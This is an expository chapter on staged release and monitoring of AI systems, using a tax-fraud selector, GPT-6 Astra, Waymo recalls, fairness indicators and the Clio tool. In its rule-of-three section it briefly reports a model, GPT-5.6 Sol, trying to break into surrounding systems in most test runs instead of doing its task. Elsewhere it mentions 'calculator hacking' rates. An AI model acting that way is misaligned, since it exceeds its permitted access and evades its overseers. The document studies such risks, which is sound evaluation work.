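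The organisation can next run the system in *shadow mode*, alongside the existing process but with its output hidden from staff. The selector would read this year's declarations as they arrived and store its suggestions where no civil servant could see them. The department would learn how the selector copes with current data and where its choices differ from those of the staff. It could also count the suggestions by group before anyone received a letter. However, it would not learn how civil servants behave when a machine has already marked a file as suspicious.

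*Internal use* gives the output to people who can act on it. Some clerks may stop reading the files that the selector passes over, and others may ignore the selector altogether. But employees are not typical users, because they know that the system is new and whom to complain to, and few of them try to abuse it. Internal use of a capable agent is also itself a risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that safeguards against unauthorised actions by its GPT-6 Astra model have to cover development inside the company as well as release.

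A *small trial* brings in outsiders, who misread instructions, have problems that no employee has and sometimes try to misuse the system. In the tax office, this is when letters first go to real taxpayers. The participants may be unusually patient, because they are often volunteers or people the organisation has picked. When the organisation instead gives the system to a *random percentage* of people, everyone still under the old process serves as a comparison group. A rise in complaints only among the 5 per cent is probably due to the selector, while a rise in both groups may be due to the new tax form.

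Some effects appear only at scale, after *general release*. Accountants, for instance, learn which declarations the selector tends to pass over and advise their clients accordingly.

### Users, tasks, autonomy and stakes

These steps mostly add users. An organisation can also widen the envelope by adding tasks, giving the system more autonomy, or raising the stakes of what it does. The tax department could add users by giving the selector to 400 civil servants instead of 40, and add tasks by including VAT returns. It could increase autonomy by letting the software send letters without a person's approval, and raise the stakes by letting a suggestion freeze somebody's refund.

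Evidence from one of these directions does little to support a move in another. Ten thousand suggestions may have caused no harm only because civil servants discarded the bad ones, so they are little evidence of what would happen if the software sent the letters itself. If the department adds a region and a new tax in the same month and complaints double, it won't know which change to reverse. It makes sense to widen in one direction at a time where possible.

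Autonomy can also grow without anyone approving it. A civil servant who used to examine ten suggested files a day and now has to examine forty will rely on the software more, although neither her permissions nor the software's have changed. Developers can add autonomy by building a new product on an AI model that is already in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026).

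### What a gate specifies

A *gate* is the set of conditions that a system must meet before it moves to the next step. Floridi and colleagues leave open how much testing should come before each wider step, but a usable gate has to specify it. For the selector's move from one region to three, it might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

- *Change*: three regions instead of one, with the same version of the network, the same tax and the same permissions.
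- *Evidence*: six months of use, including the filing deadline, with at least 500 honest taxpayers in every group that the department has listed.
- *Threshold*: in no group do honest taxpayers face more than twice the average chance of a letter.
- *Measurement*: a named team does the counting, and reports how many deliberately planted test cases its method finds.
- *Default*: if the evidence is missing or unclear, the selector stays in one region.
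- *Way back*: staff have rehearsed the rollback (a return to the earlier arrangement) and can complete it within a day.

The department should write all this down before it sees any results, because people who want to expand will find reasons why a disappointing figure doesn't count. Williams and colleagues took a similar precaution when they froze their forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, before inspecting the figures from its real use, though they admit they had updated their method after the model's release.

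The threshold also needs to account for both the number of accidents and their rate relative to use. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis tripled in a year as the company added cars, while crashes per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A limit on the number of crashes would have stopped a fleet that was getting safer per mile, but a limit based only on the rate would not have reflected the threefold increase in crashes the city had to deal with.

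### GPT-2 and weights that nobody can call back

In the best-known early staged release of a language model, OpenAI widened the envelope by publishing larger and larger versions of the model. It announced GPT-2, which writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to fabricate news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in May, then versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion, completing the process in nine months. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

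OpenAI gave "minimal evidence of misuse" as one of its reasons for publishing the larger versions of GPT-2. That evidence was weaker than a similar finding would be for ChatGPT today, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. The company could learn only of misuse that somebody else noticed and traced back to the model. The smaller versions were also less capable, so people who had found one of them useless for fabricating news might have found the largest useful. GPT-2 was weak compared with today's models, and the episode is mainly of interest as a precedent.

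Each stage was also irreversible. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it without the developer's servers. The developer can't switch those copies off or see what people do with them. It can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works, and anyone who has it can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A licence may forbid this, but the developer would have to find the copy to enforce it.

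Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can gather evidence from a hosted version, which people use through the company's servers. The release stays gradual only if the developer keeps the weights secure in the meantime. Stability AI planned a release like this in 2022 for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted release.

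One benefit of open weights, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, is that people can adapt a model to languages with few available texts, which its developer might never have served. The checks before open release should still be stricter than those at any other stage, because the release cannot be undone. For the same reason, the choice of early users matters a good deal, and the same paper suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose them to uncover a wider range of uses.

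### GPT-6 Astra, with some functions held back

GPT-6 Astra is a hosted model, and OpenAI staged its release according to who would use it and how much was at stake. OpenAI had concluded that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while strengthening protections.

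OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders later. In production, automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

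Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says that businesses were to get the model first so that they could address vulnerabilities. This is a sensible reason for a gradual release, but it provides protection and little evidence, since a few days are far too short to learn about rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's decision to limit the strongest functions to a few testers could provide both, if the company learns from those testers before it admits more people.

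### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose an assistant misbehaves in some serious way with probability *p* in each conversation. It gets through *n* independent conversations without doing so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the misbehaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. A trial of 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. If the assistant handles a billion conversations after release, about 10,000 of them will contain the misbehaviour.

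An organisation that has seen no cases can use the formula in reverse to find an upper bound on the rate. It sets the chance of a clean trial to 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and takes logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300,000 clean conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 in 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above this bound, fewer than one trial in twenty would come out clean. A single case raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

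The rule helps in judging how reassuring a result of zero is. In tests without its usual safeguards, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reports that Astra made no such attempt, but how reassuring this is depends on the number of runs. No attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a rate of 3 per cent, which would be high for a model with millions of users.

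Monitoring rarely catches everything. If it finds a fraction *d* of cases, cases are detected at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the bound on *p* rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *d*). If monitoring catches only a fifth of cases, the bound after 300,000 conversations with no detected cases rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one case, if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound if nobody finds a case and monitoring catches all | Upper bound if monitoring catches a fifth |
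|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 670 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 67,000 |

The organisation also has to estimate *d*, which it can do by planting known cases among the real ones and counting how many its monitoring finds. If monitoring finds ten of fifty planted cases, the true share could plausibly be anything from 10 to 34 per cent. Planted cases may also be easier to find than real ones, since the people who invented them knew what to look for.

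Under the rule of three, *n* conversations without a problem leave an upper bound of 3/*n* on the problem's rate. If the next step is ten times as large, it may contain up to thirty cases. A department might accept thirty clumsy letters, but thirty wrongly frozen refunds would be too many, so it would need a longer trial or a smaller increase.

Roughly thirty cases will occur if nobody intervenes, but an organisation that stops at the first case it finds will usually do less damage. If monitoring catches a fifth of cases, about five will have occurred on average by the time it catches one, and more will occur while people investigate and decide what to do. At ten million conversations a day and a rate of 1 in 100,000, a week's delay allows 700 more cases, but only seven if 1 per cent of users have the new version. This seems to me a strong argument for small steps, whatever a trial can prove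 in advance.

### Small groups, shared causes and repeated looks

The bound covers the average conversation. If only 1 per cent of the 300,000 conversations were in a minority language, the trial contained 3,000 of them, and the bound for speakers of that language is 1 in 1,000. The assistant could fail those speakers a hundred times as often as the overall bound allows without a single failure appearing in the trial.

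For the tax selector, the relevant failure is a difference between groups, which is also hard to detect with small numbers. If the selector picks 2 per cent of honest taxpayers, a group of 500 can expect about ten letters. Chance would produce twenty or more in fewer than one such group in 200. A group of fifty can expect one letter, and chance would produce two or more in about a quarter of such groups. The selector could be treating both groups equally badly, but the department would have good evidence only for the larger one. To get more evidence about small groups, it can run the trial for longer, combine several years of results or deliberately include more people from those groups.

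The formula also treats conversations as independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the 300,000 conversations came from 3,000 people who had a hundred each. If the misbehaviour depends mostly on the person, for instance on an unusual job or a way of phrasing requests, the trial contains only about 3,000 independent observations. The effective number is usually somewhere between 3,000 and 300,000. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 to 1. A modest *ρ* of 0.05 cuts the 300,000 conversations to the equivalent of about 50,000. With a failure this rare the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why conversations with many people provide more evidence than the same number with a few enthusiasts.

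Time creates the same problem. A six-week trial in summer doesn't contain the filing deadline, however many declarations pass through it.

Watching a trial closely creates a different problem, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. The usual statistical test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. If the department applies it ten times at even intervals as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. If it applies the test once to each of twenty unrelated indicators, the chance is about 64 per cent. After a few false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

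The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of looks at the data. With ten looks, each uses a threshold of 0.5 per cent instead of 5. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but it is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data, so alarms about real problems come later than they could.

A *sequential test*, of the kind the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets people check the data as often as they like. Suppose 1 in 100,000 is an acceptable rate of misbehaviour and 1 in 10,000 is not. The organisation keeps a running score of how many times more likely the data are under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. The score starts at 1. Each case multiplies it by about ten, and each 10,000 conversations without a case multiply it by about 0.4. If the organisation raises the alarm when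 the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in twenty. Two cases in the first 10,000 conversations give a score of about 41, which triggers the alarm. Two cases in 20,000 give about 17, so monitoring continues.

This caution makes no sense for the gravest harms. If a system may have caused a death, nobody should wait for a second death just because the score is still 10.

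### 275 million miles

Driverless cars show how quickly the amount of use required becomes impractical. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the work, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. The rule of three applies again here, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

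Showing that the cars are better than people takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. It criticises this and similar estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial formula above.

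Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many are on the road. Much of the evidence for widening their use can therefore come only from wider use. Developers can get some of the evidence sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones, but they then have to assume that whatever prevents these crashes also prevents fatal ones.

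### Forecasting what a trial is too small to contain

Researchers on language models have looked for ways to extract more information from each test. Ordinarily a test records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the same query to a model many times, or read the probabilities directly from the model, to estimate how likely that query is to produce the bad behaviour. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that the model has refused a hundred times may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour is:

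1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The earlier formula covers the special case in which every query is equally dangerous. In practice, a few queries often account for much of the risk, and the more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst one is likely to be.

Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a pattern. Let *Q* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of *Q* shrinks by roughly the same factor. As an invented example, suppose *Q* is 1 in a million for one query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for one query in 1,000. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, *Q* will be about 1 in 460 for one query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for one in 100,000. The method fits the trend to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so a developer who had tested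 only a thousand queries could forecast these values.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. This is useful for judging whether a danger is remote or close, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to widen use. They never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users change what they ask once they know what a model can do, and people trying to abuse it change their queries faster.

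Other methods make rare behaviour more common during the test and then correct for this. The classic method is *importance sampling*, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies to a model's replies to a given query. Researchers draw the replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the real model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to give each such reply, the estimate is one in a million, and a few hundred samples may be enough to reach it. It is hard to build an unsafe model that fails in the same ways as the real one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the real model. The researchers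 have the model write many replies at once, pause it partway, and shift the remaining effort towards the beginnings that look most likely to lead to bad replies.

All these estimates depend on the queries researchers start with. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models for replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources and found that the estimated probability varied substantially with the set of prompts.

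The replay method of Williams and colleagues is the most likely to use the right queries, because it takes them from real users. It is also the one whose forecasts a developer has compared with later use. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real rate was 35.2.

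Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between their test set-up and the live product. Engineers can reduce those differences, but doing so doesn't remove the limit set by the number of conversations replayed. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

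### Waymo's next city, and its next road

Waymo has gathered more evidence from use than almost any other operator of an AI system, and its record shows that even very extensive use can fail to reveal some problems. The company began in Phoenix and added cities one by one. By July 2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding two million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo claimed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and two independent analyses supported its claim that they were safer.

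On 20 August 2025 Waymo released new software that changed how its cars predict what others on the road will do. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing and its stop arm was out. American law requires drivers to wait, because children may be crossing.

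Waymo's chronology appears in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that such cases had become more frequent, and found the cause. They sent out a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December Waymo decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of the software update, which Waymo could install on every car because it owns them all, but nobody could do this for every copy of a published model.

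The 100 million miles gave little assurance against this fault, because cars with different software had driven them. Every update that alters how a system makes decisions partly resets the count. This risk is also better measured per encounter with a stopped school bus than per mile, because a car may drive thousands of miles without meeting one and will meet hardly any in the summer holidays.

People outside Waymo were also watching its cars. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about a Waymo car and a school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. The district later reported five more from November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

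On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from federal investigators' preliminary findings. The car had stopped and the person was wrong, so better software would not have prevented the mistake. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

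Meanwhile Waymo had also widened its envelope to include freeways. In November 2025 it began to offer driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, at first only to some riders. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron quotes the company's co-chief executive as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and one of its engineering directors as saying that collisions at higher speeds are more severe.

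Roadworks were one of those edge cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area. Because all the cars ran the same system, whatever misled one was likely to mislead others. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in 3,871 cars and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

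After an empty Waymo car drove into deep water on 20 April, the company narrowed its "approved scope of operation" the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while its engineers worked on a lasting fix. An operator who has written down an envelope can shrink it quickly, long before anyone understands the fault. The first reduction may be too small, though. In May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

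On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, south of San Francisco, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that, to return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The announced conditions don't specify how many of each the cars must handle. If the department would tolerate one failure in a thousand construction zones, Waymo would need about 3,000 clean passages by the rule of three, with a specialist at the wheel and every takeover counted as a failure.

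## How can monitoring detect an effect on values, and not only a fault?

An engineer can count how often a driverless car enters a closed construction zone, because each entry is a visible fault. The tax-fraud selector could be unfair without any such fault. To detect unfairness, the department has to decide what to count and which people to compare.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring. Four check whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, and whether it complies with the rules. The other two are more relevant to values. *Human factors* monitoring examines how people and the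 system interact, and *large-scale impacts* monitoring examines the system's broad downstream effects. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. For large-scale impacts, Rao and colleagues found that there is still no agreed way to measure whether a system benefits anyone.

### From a value to an indicator

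Umbrello and van de Poel use a *values hierarchy*, which van de Poel published in 2013, to turn an abstract value into something engineers can build. The value is at the top, norms below it specify what respecting the value requires, and design requirements are at the bottom. One value may need several norms. For the German pandemic app, they translate the prevention of harm into technical requirements through two norms, one about privacy and one about fairness. Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards to check which value a requirement serves.

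A design requirement tells engineers what to build. Monitoring needs a fourth level, the *indicator*, a measurable sign of whether the system's use respects or damages the value. For the selector, the four levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Norm | The department should not burden honest people more because of the group they belong to |
| Design requirement | Train the network so that honest taxpayers in every listed group have about the same chance of selection |
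| Indicator | The share of honest taxpayers in each group who received a letter this quarter |

Each step down makes the value easier to measure but also narrower. Fairness could also require that an official listens to an explanation, or that the letter is worded as a question rather than an accusation. The indicator in the table covers neither, so the department needs several indicators for one value. It should also write down how each one connects to a norm, so that if somebody later proposes dropping an indicator to save money, everyone can see which norm would go unmonitored.

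Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the *streetlight effect* and *Goodhart's law*. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are easy to get. A tax office, for example, may monitor the number of letters it sends and the revenue they bring in because it already counts both. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose the department ranks its offices by how few honest taxpayers they write to. An official can improve the figure by recording a small arithmetic slip as an "irregularity", so that the taxpayer no longer counts as honest, even though the same people still get the same letters. The department can limit this by asking staff who aren't judged by the indicator to recheck some of the files.

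### When two indicators of fairness disagree

People who measure in good faith can still get two different answers. In this invented example, for both groups, the selector picks half of the fraudulent declarations and 1 per cent of the honest ones. A civil servant writes to everyone whose declaration it picks.

| | Sole traders | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest declarations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
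| Fraudulent declarations | 200 | 50 |
| Letters to honest taxpayers | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to fraudulent taxpayers | 100 | 25 |
| Chance that an honest taxpayer gets a letter | 1% | 1% |
| Share of letters that go to honest taxpayers | 50% | 80% |

The selector treats the two groups alike in that an honest person in either group is equally likely to get a letter. But a trade union could object that four out of five letters to employees are baseless, compared with half of those to sole traders.

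The department could respond by making the selector flag fewer employees, until only half of the letters to employees are baseless. Suppose it does this without missing any more fraud. It now writes to 25 fraudulent employees and 25 honest ones, so an honest employee's chance of getting a letter falls to 0.25 per cent. An honest sole trader is four times as likely as an honest employee to get one, which gives sole traders grounds for complaint.

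The conflict comes from arithmetic. For each group:

odds that a letter reaches a fraudster = odds of fraud in the group × (share of fraud caught ÷ share of honest people picked)

For sole traders, this gives 1/50 × 50, or one fraudulent recipient for each honest one. For employees, it gives 1/200 × 50, or one fraudulent recipient for every four honest ones. If the selector has the same error rates for both groups, the last factor is also the same, so the odds must differ if one group commits more fraud. A selector that never picked an honest person would avoid the conflict, but none exists.

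The norm must determine which indicator matters more. The norm in the first table concerns the burden on honest people, so comparing their chances of getting a letter matters more. Civil servants can still use the share of baseless letters to judge how much to trust a suggestion. This share is also much easier to calculate, because the department needs only the files it has opened. An office that relies on the data it already has will therefore tend to adopt this indicator without having decided that it expresses the right norm.

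### The declarations that nobody opened

The example assumes that somebody knows how much fraud each group commits, but a real department knows only about the fraud it has found. It would have a record of the 100 fraudulent sole traders the selector picked, but not of the 100 the selector missed. A selector that was good at spotting undeclared cash and useless at spotting offshore companies would look successful in every report, even though its mistakes would favour the rich.

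The department can estimate how much fraud the selector misses by checking a random sample of the declarations it did not select. Sole traders filed 10,000 of these, of which 100 are fraudulent, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten frauds. With so few cases, the total number missed could plausibly be between about 50 and 180, and the selector might be catching anywhere from a third to two thirds of the fraud. A sample of the same size from employees would contain only two or three frauds, too few to compare the groups.

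The civil servants who check these files should not know which ones the selector picked. Otherwise they will probably look harder at the selected files, find more wrong with them and make the selector appear better than it is.

Most AI systems have some version of this problem. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for checking a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable once the system is in use. A random sample supplies some of these answers, but officials must then examine the affairs of people selected only by chance, and about 990 of the 1,000 sole traders in the sample are honest.

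### Over-reliance in a classroom

A department can count letters, but a loss of autonomy is harder to measure because it may be that people have stopped doing something. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a method for concerns of this kind. The name stands for its six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend.

The paper's example is a chatbot in schools. In the first stage, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they expect and fear. If these groups fear over-reliance, the evaluators turn that concern into a *construct*, a named idea precise enough to study. Here, the construct is that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of making their own decisions and judgments. In the second stage, the evaluators choose what to observe, such as changes in how people review the chatbot's content, and design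 tests for a realistic setting. They then run the tests with people, connect the results to the original concern, and report them in a form the school can use. The last stage is continuous monitoring, in which people outside the technical team help identify major changes in how the school uses the chatbot.

CIRCLE differs from the values hierarchy mainly in where it starts. For the values hierarchy, Umbrello and van de Poel take some of their values from international lists, while for CIRCLE, Schwartz and colleagues begin with what people in a particular place say matters to them. Both methods keep a written record of which concern each number measures.

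A monitoring figure can be ambiguous. A school might count how often teachers change the marks a chatbot suggests. If the figure falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the teachers may have stopped checking, or the chatbot may have improved. To find out which, the school could insert a few wrong marks and count how many the teachers correct, as long as it then corrects any they miss.

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate outputs, what people do with them, and the long-term results. They point out that some psychological harm linked to chatbots comes from months of interaction rather than any single reply. A test that grades replies one at a time would miss this harm. CIRCLE is a proposal, and its classroom example is an illustration without results. They also concede that many teams could not sustain this work alone.

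### What each channel can show

An organisation can get its evidence from at least six channels, which have different gaps.

| Channel | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance logs | Errors, delays, and selections by group and over time | What people do with the outputs; use on personal accounts |
| Automated classification of conversations | Patterns across very many conversations | Intentions, rare events, and whatever happens after the conversation |
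| User surveys | Trust, confusion and frustration | People who don't answer; effects that users don't notice |
| Complaints and incident reports | Harms that nobody expected, described by the people concerned | People who don't know that a system was involved; harms spread thinly over many people |
| Outside audits | Problems that the organisation would rather not find | Whatever the auditors may not see; changes after they leave |
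| Field observation | How staff really use the outputs, and how they get round them | Most places and most days; behaviour that changes in front of an observer |

The first three channels have a serious gap because they cover only the people who use the system. The selector's log records what forty civil servants clicked. It includes taxpayers only as files, so it doesn't show that one of them was frightened by the letter and paid a demand she could have contested. Assistants have the same problem. If a landlord asks a chatbot to draft letters refusing repairs, the log can show that the landlord was satisfied, but even a program that classifies the conversation well can't determine what happened to the tenants. An organisation that monitors only usage data therefore has no information about how the system affects such indirect stakeholders from the day it is released.

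Complaints are much better evidence that a kind of problem exists than of how common it is, because anyone can complain but not everyone does. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or if they don't know they can. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore automated surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria and, according to another participant, depend heavily on what reaches the news. Rao and colleagues also repeat a question from the literature about how a reporting system can capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one case. Bias in the tax office is such a harm. Fewer complaints can even be a sign of more problems, since the people who trust an office least may be the least likely to write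 to it.

Outside auditors could fill some of these gaps, but their methods are immature. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that look beyond the AI model to how a system's parts and surroundings work together. Nearly two thirds of these proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. In aerospace, such audits must be independent, follow a traceable process, and test for a fault at the level where it occurs, so a system-wide fault requires testing the whole system. Davis and colleagues report that AI audits often lack independence, and that auditors' access to information strongly affects what they can examine.

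The third condition is especially important for values. An auditor who receives only the selector's network could approve every input and never learn how officials treat the people the selector picks. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3 per cent target the full system.

No channel is enough alone, so it makes sense to use them in sequence. For example, a few seasonal workers complain that the office keeps writing to them. An analyst counts the letters by occupation and finds that seasonal workers receive three times the average. An observer then spends a week with the civil servants and notices that they treat any gap in earnings as suspicious once the software has picked the file. Nobody would have thought to count seasonal workers without the complaint, and the department would have blamed only the software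 if the observer had not watched the civil servants work.

### Clio

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI assistant Claude, built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model summarises an attribute of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out private details.
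2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
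6. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a sample of one million conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10 per cent. Smaller groups of users asked Claude to interpret their dreams or run a fantasy role-playing game. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elderly care.

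One of Anthropic's safety investigations is more relevant to values. Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found them working together to produce spam, and banned them. Bias in the tax selector would likewise show only in the pattern of its letters.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers, which look for known kinds of misuse. Claude scored conversations for how worrying they seemed, and Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations where this score and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Comparing two methods is an easy way to find errors, but it can't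 reveal a mistake that both make.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can recover topics but weaker evidence about harms, because the researchers generated each test conversation to fit a category, and a distressed person's conversation may not fit one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove the absence of a pattern, isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, and doesn't show how conversations affect the world outside them.

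### Values in Claude's replies

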